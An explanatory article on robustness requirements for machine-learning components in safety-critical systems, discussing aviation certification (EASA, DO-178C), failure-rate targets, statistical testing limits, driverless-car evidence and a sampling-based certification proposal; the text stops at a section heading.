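# Robustness requirements for machine learning in safety-critical systems, and why research methods often fall short of them

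## What robustness and assurance mean for a learned component

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to keep its required performance when its inputs are adverse, unusual or hostile. It matters most in safety-critical systems, meaning those whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft, weapons and many medical devices. Before such a system enters service, an aviation regulator, military test organisation or medical regulator wants assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by documented evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have produced that evidence for conventional software for decades, but they have far less practice producing it for components that learned their behaviour from data.

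One example is software that uses a camera on an approaching aircraft to report whether a runway is in view. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used a visual landing system of this kind, developed with the company Daedalean, as a worked case in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024).

### How a model gets its behaviour

A programmer could try to write rules for recognising a runway, such as looking for two converging edges, white threshold markings and a painted number. Machine learning replaces the rules with a mathematical function that has a fixed form and many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, developers collect images and people label each one with the right answer. A training algorithm runs the images through the function, and a loss function measures how far each output is from its label. The algorithm then adjusts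 the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings such as network size. They hold back the test set until the end, to estimate how the finished model will perform on images it has never processed. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other sets. It also warns that developers who improve a model after a disappointing test may have spoiled that test set and may need to collect another. Once the model passes, developers freeze its parameters.

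A good test result predicts performance on new images only if they come from the same distribution as the test images, meaning the same mix of airports, seasons, cameras and weather. EASA includes this condition in its definition of generalisation, the ability to do well on unseen data.

For conventional avionics software, engineers write requirements for the whole system, break them down into requirements for each part, write code to meet them, and trace the code back to the requirement it serves. They can't do the same for the million parameters of a model that recognises runways, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a runway looks like. EASA (2026) observed in a conference paper that the behaviour of a learned model is inseparable from its data and its learning process, and that requirements may not describe it fully. In practice, the labelled images serve as part of the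 specification. If they include no wet runways, that part of the specification is incomplete, and reviewers can't discover the omission by reading the code.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes why testers at the US Department of Defense find these systems difficult to assure. Small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, theory typically offers no guarantee of behaviour, and nobody can test every condition. Testers cannot try every input to most conventional programs either, but a reviewer who reads ordinary code can see which inputs the program handles in the same way, and so can argue from one tested case to similar ones. With a neural network, extending a test result to similar inputs needs separate justification.

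### Hazards, claims and evidence

Safety engineers have established terms for this work, and Kapusta and colleagues take many of theirs from the US military's system safety standard. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. A mishap is an event that results in harm, and risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For the runway camera, one hazard is a report of a runway where there is only a straight stretch of motorway. The mishap would be an attempt to land there. The risk depends on how often the model makes that error and on whether something else would reveal it in time, such as the pilot's own view or a satellite position.

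Verification means checking a product against its requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the product built to them, suit the real use. A camera system could meet a requirement to detect runways in daylight and still fail validation because the operator flies mostly at dusk. (The validation set used during training has nothing to do with validation in this sense.)

An assurance case ties the evidence together. Kapusta and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a particular claim is true. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. For the runway camera, developers might break that claim into smaller ones:

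- The images represent the airports, lighting and weather in which the aircraft will operate.
- The detection rate meets a numerical target that follows from the severity of a failure.
- Performance holds when the lens is dirty or the sun is low.
- When the camera leaves the conditions it was built for, the pilot gets an alert in time to take over.

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence, from an audit of the data to flight trials. A measurement of robustness supports only one branch of the argument. Kapusta and colleagues start from the premise that no system is free of risk, so the case has to state the remaining risk, and the people responsible have to accept it.

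For a learned component, "within its defined scope" means within its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, the description of this domain should cover the range and distribution of each operating parameter, such as visibility, sun angle or distance to the runway, and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a system might work at five kilometres in clear air but only at two in haze. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats such definitions as central to learning assurance, EASA's name for the process that replaces ordinary software assurance for learned components.

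Developers can only list the parameters they think of. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it lies inside the domain as written but would have fallen outside it had the developers included another parameter. For example, a runway under a film of water that reflects the sky could satisfy every stated limit on visibility, sun angle and distance, and still look unlike anything in the training data.

### Noise, shift and attack

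Ordinary noise is always present. At dusk the runway camera's sensor adds grain to the image, and vibration blurs it a little. These changes are small, random, and unrelated to the model's weaknesses.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the developers gathered their images in summer, and the aircraft then flies to an airport where snow covers the runway and hides its markings. The camera still takes sharp pictures, but they come from a different population than the training images. Each such picture is an out-of-distribution input. If the training data had included enough winter approaches, a snowy runway would be a difficult case within the domain rather than a shift.

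In a deliberate attack, someone changes an input to make the model get it wrong, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. EASA gives the case of images projected onto a runway, which could lead a landing assistant to warn the pilot of an object that is not there. Unlike random noise, an attacker can try many changes and keep the one that works, so a failure too rare to turn up by chance may still be easy to produce. How easy depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. For example, projecting an image onto the runway requires a projector and a view of the runway, while altering individual pixels requires access to the aircraft's electronics.

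### Average error and worst-case error

The usual test score estimates the average error:

E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is the correct answer for it. The model is f, and its output is f(x). The loss measures how bad that output is; the simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, or average, over the distribution of pairs of x and y.

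Much research on robustness concerns a different quantity, the worst-case error:

E[max over d in S of loss(f(x+d), y)]

The symbol d is a change added to the input, pixel by pixel. S, the perturbation set, is the set of changes considered, for instance every change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Because the maximum is inside the average, it selects the change in S that produces the largest error for each image separately. As long as S includes making no change, the worst-case error cannot be lower than the average error.

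Average-case and worst-case accuracy can be as far apart as 99% and 0%. A very simple model might take images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. It adds the brightness of some pixels, subtracts that of the rest, adds a constant, and reports a runway if the total is above zero. The model classifies 99 of 100 test images correctly, so its average error is 0.01. In those 99 images, the total is between 1,000 and 5,000 away from zero.

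Let S contain every change of at most one brightness level per pixel, which is far too little for a person to notice, and suppose that no pixel is already fully black or fully white. In an image with a runway, an attacker can darken each pixel that counts positively by one level and brighten each pixel that counts negatively by one level. Each change lowers the total by 1, so the total falls by 10,000, to below zero. The opposite changes make the classifier label every empty scene a runway. The classifier already mislabeled the hundredth image without any changes. The worst-case error is therefore 1, and the worst-case accuracy is 0%.

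Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one level, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 100 (the square root of 10,000). The smallest margin is ten times that, so a tester who added random noise to the images would find no problem. Real networks are more complex than a simple sum, but they also have thousands of inputs through which small, coordinated changes can build up.

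The worst-case figure covers only the changes in S, so it is not necessarily the one to trust. Snow on a runway can alter thousands of pixels by a hundred levels each, so a model with a perfect worst-case score for one-level changes may still fail when it snows. Neither formula, as it stands, accounts for distribution shift, because both average over one fixed distribution and a shift replaces that distribution with another. A very poor worst-case score may also matter little where nobody has the means or the motive to attack. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) contrast a self-driving car, for which protection against attacks is crucial, with an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread, for which it may be irrelevant.

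Average accuracy can also hide failures that occur without an attacker. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency, listed among its open difficulties what an accuracy of 95% means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. If the runway camera's errors are spread evenly over all approaches, the next frame will probably correct each one. If 5% of the images show a low sun and the model fails on exactly those, its accuracy is still 95%, but the system is useless for landing into a low sun.

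### One word, several meanings

People who ask for robustness do not all want the same thing. EASA's 2024 guidance distinguishes stability from robustness. Stability means that the model gives consistent outputs under ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise. Robustness concerns adverse inputs, including out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial cases, and situations that are rare on one operating parameter or on several at once. For the whole system, EASA defines robustness as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue for comment, which would extend the guidance to further AI techniques and to advanced automation.

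EASA's MLEAP project found that the joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) tend to call both ideas robustness, since a property that must hold in "any" condition covers both regular and adverse inputs. Tamponi and colleagues trace the phrase to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks that is also the only international document on robustness the EU has so far adopted as a standard. No component could meet the requirement if "any" were read literally. The word "foreseeable" at least lets an applicant argue about which conditions count.

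EASA's mathematical definition of stability complicates its own division between stability and robustness. The definition requires the output f(x′) to lie within a distance ε of f(x) whenever the altered input x′ lies within a distance δ of the original x, even if an attacker picked x′. The toy model above would pass a test with random sensor noise, which is roughly the test EASA anticipates for stability, but it would not satisfy the formula. The formula for "stability" is therefore close to what many machine-learning researchers mean by "robustness". It also compares the two outputs only with each other, not with the right answer y, so a model that misses the same runway in a hundred nearly identical frames would still count as stable.

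Researchers use the word "robustness" even more loosely. Tamponi and colleagues found that computer-vision papers have used it for plain accuracy on a test set, performance on blurred or noisy images, generalisation to new domains and resistance to attack. In text classification, it can mean that a prediction stays the same when words are substituted. Often, though, a "robust" model is only one that resists small worst-case changes, where S is a set of tiny changes to pixels. This definition is popular partly because it is exact, so once S is fixed, two methods can be compared on the same measure.

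Tamponi and colleagues suggest asking of any robustness claim what should stay stable and under which changes. The answers depend on the use. A filter that selects videos for children should maintain its precision, so that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shoplifting detector may need to maintain its recall, the share of thefts it catches, and its operators may tolerate false alarms. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, specifies no metrics or thresholds.

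A research method might prove that no one-level change to any pixel alters the model's output on most of a test set. This result is precise, but it covers only one model, one perturbation set and one collection of images. The authority deciding whether to approve the runway camera must consider fog, a scratched lens, an airport missing from the training data and perhaps an attacker with a projector, and it needs an argument connecting all of these to the risk of an accident. Each family of methods should therefore be assessed by whether it produces the evidence its users must show.

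## From safety targets to failure rates, and what testing can show

Approval of a large aircraft starts from a permitted failure rate. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules requires failures that would do more harm to occur less often, and European guidance uses the same classes. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide to complying with the rule, gives the permitted average rates as orders of magnitude, where 10⁻³ is one in a thousand and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.

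| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such failure proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100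 = 10⁻⁹.

The target covers a whole fleet, although a billion hours is far longer than any single aircraft flies. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They did not think the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

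The FAA requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. It also does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The figures apply only to "statistically controllable" causes, such as parts that wear out at a known rate. For design mistakes in complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing, checking and tracing requirements that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. Makers of conventional avionics software therefore do not have to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A learned component fits this division badly because its mistakes come from its design but also have a rate, which anyone with a labelled test set can estimate.

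### Dividing the permitted rate among components

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how reliable each component must be. They put the dangerous event at the top and list below it the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough, and their probabilities roughly add. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

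Suppose the runway camera guides an automatic landing, and the event at the top is a descent towards something that is not a runway. The permitted rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The designers reserve half of it for causes unrelated to the camera, which leaves 5×10⁻¹⁰. A satellite position check compares each reported runway with a map and misses one false report in 10,000. The camera can therefore be allowed to report a false runway up to 5×10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in 200,000 hours. Without the check, the limit would be once in two billion hours.

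Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if whatever makes the camera fail does not also make the check fail, which is hard to show. Hidden failures must meet further conditions. In one of the FAA's worked examples, an accident requires both an active failure with a probability of 2.5×10⁻⁷ and a hidden failure that can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, with a probability of 4×10⁻³. The product is 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the FAA limits the probability of the hidden failure to 10⁻³.

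### How long a failure-free test must run

The simplest evidence for a failure rate is a long test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. It survives one hour with probability 1 − p and n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. A tester wants this probability to be at most α, so that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely produce a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α and solving for n gives

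n = ln(1/α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the failure-free test must last about three times the average interval between failures to be demonstrated. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is 3×10⁹ hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 10 hours a day accumulates 3.65 million hours a year and would need about 820 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Retraining produces a new model, so the count restarts from zero.

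The camera with the satellite check needs only 600,000 flight hours, which the same fleet flies in two months and a fleet of ten would fly in 16 years.

All these hours must also resemble real service. Flying the same approach in clear weather for 600,000 hours would not show how the system performs in fog. A tester also cannot reach the total sooner by counting images, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and most are nearly identical to the one before.

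### The case that testing alone cannot do it

Two papers from 1993 established that testing alone cannot demonstrate such rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running a single copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

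Butler and Finelli next challenged the reliability growth model. Developers normally repair a program whenever it fails, and a growth model uses the lengthening intervals between failures to predict the reliability of the repaired version. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six experimental programs. In one of them, repairs had cut the failure probability from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 by the sixth fault. A control program that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the mission target. According to the model, the experimental program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years. Estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued to such low failure probabilities.

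They found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control software handles ten inputs a second or more. The exception is more relevant to a landing camera, which views a new runway only a few times a day, and a simulator could run through approaches much faster than an aircraft can fly them. Faster testing helps only if the simulated approaches contain the same surprises as real ones, and nobody has the data to check that for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

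Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Prior knowledge can make up for a shorter test, but it must then supply nearly all of the confidence. In their example, an assessor who requires an even chance of a million failure-free hours and tests for only a thousand must essentially believe before testing that the program meets the requirement.

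They then considered where such a strong belief could come from. One possible source is a good record with the same development method. After n successes in n projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. Another is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence raised the achievable level only slightly. They preferred to design the wider system so that no program has to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

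Measurement can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He concluded from this that standards are unlikely to require a reliability figure, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

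### Combining tests with prior evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference is the most developed reply to the 1993 papers. It lets an assessor use prior evidence without inventing a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those statements.

Suppose that reviews and proofs justify a probability θ that a program contains no dangerous fault at all. With probability 1 − θ it does contain one and fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. Such a program survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt) and then fails in the next hour with probability of about λ. The product of the two is largest when λ = 1/t. At a much higher rate the program would probably have failed during the test, and at a much lower rate it would probably not fail in the next hour either. Inserting the worst value gives

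chance of failure in the next hour ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ · e · t)

With θ = 0.9 and a million failure-free hours, the chance is at most 4×10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁶ for an assessor with no opinion. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁹ takes 41 million hours, or 11 years for the fleet of 1,000. With θ = 0.99, this takes the fleet about one year.

The mathematics works, so the dispute is now about θ. By the formula for past projects, a belief of 0.99 would require 98 successes in a row, and nobody can watch a finished program run and confirm that it is free of faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how well anyone can judge whether a program is fault-free. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that the bounds testers obtain in practice are not low enough for avionics.

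The difficulty is worse for a neural network. A short program that closes a valve might be free of faults, but a camera model that mislabels one test image in a hundred is certainly not, so its θ is zero. The method also allows an assessor to start from a belief that the model's failure rate is below some small value, but that belief needs its own evidence, which a test score of 99% does not provide.

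### Bounds on performance with new data

Machine learning has its own theory of what a finite sample can establish. A generalisation bound is a probabilistic limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on the data already seen. EASA, which wants applicants to provide such bounds, defines the generalisation gap G as the absolute difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound takes the form

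P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. The concept paper gives a classical example:

G < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

N is the number of training samples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, d is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen.

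Large networks have very large VC dimensions. With d = 10⁶ and a tolerated gap of 0.01, the formula requires about 10¹¹ training samples. With a million samples, it guarantees only that the two error rates differ by less than 83 percentage points. The bound is so weak because training picks one model from the family after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model that training might have picked. EASA concedes that for large models the bounds are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data, though it does not rule out sharper bounds in future.

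A held-out test set avoids the problem, because the guarantee then has to cover only the one finished model, and the flexibility of its family drops out of the calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the test error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²) for n independent test images. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 15,000 images are enough. Limiting the difference in both directions, as EASA's definition does, takes about 18,400. If the developers try 100 models on the same test set and keep the best, they need about 38,000 for the one-sided guarantee.

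A collection of 15,000 labelled images is modest by current standards, and it guarantees only that the camera's true error is at most one percentage point higher than measured. Even if the model made no mistakes on these images, the earlier formula would show only that its error rate is below about one in 5,000. The images must also be independent, and 15,000 frames from 50 approaches contain much less information than one frame from each of 15,000 approaches.

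Neither kind of bound holds under distribution shift. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), therefore calls checking the distribution of incoming data "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

### Driverless cars, where fleets accumulate the evidence

Road vehicles have a looser safety target than aircraft, and the fleet is already in use. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 3×10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 300 times the rate permitted for one catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft.

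Even this seemed impractical a decade ago. In the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into service.

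The driverless taxi company Waymo has since accumulated much of its mileage in service. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. The estimates were more precise for less severe crashes, which are more common.

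The result is good evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. The mileage is about a fifth of RAND's smallest figure, and at the national average rate, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Several software versions drove those miles, so pooling them assumes that no update made the cars less safe. Waymo could collect this evidence because it was allowed to carry passengers before the evidence was complete, and because cars have enough minor crashes to reveal a trend early. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before passengers board, and the relevant failures should never occur in the life of the fleet.

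### A 2026 proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to apply numerical targets to AI in general. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US framework sets an acceptable failure rate or a way to verify one. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a perturbation set, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer would then estimate the failure rate by sampling, and the system would pass if the upper limit of the estimate was below the authority's figure.

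The estimate comes from two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one image that the model classifies correctly and generates many randomly altered copies within the perturbation set. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither tool requires access to the model's internals.

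Separating the two stages is the best part of the proposal. It forces someone with public authority to state how much risk is acceptable, and it produces a claim that another laboratory can retest. The statistics are much less convincing at the level Levy and Perl choose for their example, an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is about 2×10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. If the test produced no failures, a direct calculation would require only 4.6×10⁹ samples. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it doesn't take into account that the failure rate is tiny.

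A few thousand samples can confirm the shape of a normal curve only near its middle, and a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average. The curve assigns a probability to events that far out, but the samples contain no such events to check it against. Butler and Finelli objected to the same kind of extrapolation in growth models. The validation that Levy and Perl cite is also too coarse to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer. In a test on text with typing errors, where the scores were not normally distributed, it was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is more than a million times the braking target.

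Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, out-of-distribution inputs, fairness and explainability from the certificate, and they warn that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures. The certificate doesn't cover ordinary mistakes either, because gRoMA starts only from images that the model already classifies correctly. A braking system that misses one pedestrian in twenty in perfect visibility could still get an excellent score. Levy and Perl call their braking example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

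They cite aviation as proof that regulators can verify quantitative thresholds for highly complex systems. Aviation sets such thresholds, but it relies on development assurance for design errors in complex software because nobody could verify by testing that the software meets them. Sampling is more useful for looser targets. At a limit of one failure in a thousand, the Hoeffding calculation requires about 2.3 million samples, which a developer can run in a day or so. Those samples could support a claim about sensor noise for a component whose fault tree includes a dependable independent check.

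## What aviation regulators ask for

Development assurance for conventional avionics software means following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA issued in 2011 and that Europe uses under the name ED-12C. Neither the European nor the US regulator has finished an equivalent for neural networks, but the European agency, EASA, has published draft objectives that are detailed enough to compare with what research can deliver.

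### How DO-178C works

Before anyone writes code, the aircraft's safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
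| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

Level E software cannot affect safety and has no objectives to meet.

Developers first write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to work from, and then write the code. They also record the links between these stages, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and any piece of code back to its requirement. Developers must justify or remove code that has no requirement behind it, because it may do something nobody intended.

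Test engineers derive their tests from the requirements too. They try normal inputs and then abnormal ones, such as an impossible altitude or a sensor message that never arrives. DO-178C calls the tests with abnormal inputs robustness tests.

Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests ran. Suppose a thrust reverser may open only if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a mechanic has switched on maintenance mode. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four of the eight possible combinations. At level C, running the statement once is enough. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

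### Why these steps lose their meaning for a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies inputs by parameters, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Developers can trace every line of it to a requirement, so DO-178C still suits this part of the work. But the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which training adjusts to lower the loss on the training images. Developers cannot justify an individual parameter by tracing it to a requirement, and they cannot remove it as unneeded code either.

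Structural coverage becomes too easy to achieve. In many networks, the only decision in the code is whether a sum is above zero. The neuron outputs the sum if it is and zero if it isn't. A single photograph will produce both positive and negative sums, so it runs every line and both outcomes of the decision. Even a photograph unrelated to runways could therefore give a runway detector full coverage at level A. Inputs differ in which combination of neurons they set to zero, and 10,000 neurons have up to 2^10,000 such combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

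Robustness tests as DO-178C defines them have a similar problem. Every pixel in a picture of a snow-covered runway has a brightness between 0 and 255, so a check for out-of-range values finds nothing abnormal.

The FAA, the US regulator, likewise concludes on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and replaces it only for the layers that learn from data.

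### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA's learning assurance process adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The applicant (the company seeking approval) works down from requirements to data and training, then up by verifying the trained model. It then goes down again to convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and up again to verify the converted model and then the whole component against its requirements. The process is guidance, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

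Applicants begin with a plan and a list of requirements for the learned component, including its safety targets and its ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They define its operational design domain, which may be narrower than the range of conditions in which the aircraft operates. For example, an airliner might land in 800 metres of visibility even though its runway camera is designed for three kilometres or more. The domain also needs parameters that matter only to the camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration. EASA expects experts on the aircraft system and on the component to review all of these.

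The data requirements cover where the images come from, how people label them, and how complete and representative the collection is. Applicants may fill gaps with altered copies of real images or with synthetic ones. They may also remove outliers, but this can reduce robustness. For example, an image of a runway half under snow looks like an outlier, but deleting it removes one of the few examples of bad conditions.

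Some design choices create new requirements, which EASA calls derived requirements. For example, if the team merges each block of 16 pixels into one to make the model run faster, a distant runway three pixels wide may disappear. Applicants must pass derived requirements on to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

### What applicants must show about the trained model

EASA's objectives for the learning stage run from LM-01 to LM-16, and two of them concern generalisation. Under LM-04 the applicant provides a generalisation bound, and under LM-14 checks it against the test set. This check would be informative if the bound were tight, but with the classical bound of 83 percentage points for a large network, a model with 1% training error and 80% test error would pass.

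Under LM-11, the applicant analyses the stability of training. The resulting models should behave alike even if some training images change, some labels are wrong or the parameters start from different random values. Conventional software doesn't have this problem, because compiling the same code twice with the same tools gives the same program. Ten training runs on nearly the same images may give ten models that all score 99% but make different mistakes. Even with good data and a careful process, it is then hard to predict which mistakes the approved model will make. The analysis also takes a lot of computation, since each variation means training the model again.

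Under LM-12 the applicant verifies that the finished model is stable under small input fluctuations across the whole operational design domain. Covering the whole domain is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, in which the applicant divides the domain into small boxes, each covering a narrow range of every parameter, and checks the data and the model's stability in each box. Ten parameters with five ranges each give about 9.8 million boxes. A test set of 15,000 images, which was enough to estimate average error to within one percentage point, would leave more than 99.8% of them empty. Twenty parameters give about 10¹⁴ boxes. Some combinations are physically impossible and engineers can group others, but they then have to justify the grouping. LM-16 explicitly requires the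 applicant to confirm that the verification is complete.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. For the runway camera, these would include:

- an edge case, such as the sun at the lowest angle the domain allows;
- a corner case, in which several parameters are extreme together, such as low sun, haze and maximum distance;
- an out-of-distribution input, such as snow if the domain excludes it;
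- an adversarial case, such as an image that someone projects onto the runway.

The camera should still find the runway in low sun, which is within the domain, but there is no guarantee that it will on snow, which is outside it. The safe outcome on snow is an alert to the pilot, so EASA wants the requirements to include detection of unfamiliar inputs. EASA also leaves the pass mark to the applicant's own requirements, so one company's "robust" camera could meet a weaker standard than another's. Even a perfect score doesn't show much if the applicant tested only mild glare.

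*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers turned to formal verification because no finite test set can cover the whole domain. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined it in a joint report in 2023, and EASA says the results identified formal methods as an efficient means of meeting certification objectives. However, EASA acknowledges in its 2024 concept paper that current technology may fail to meet some of these objectives.

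### Repeating the evidence on flight hardware

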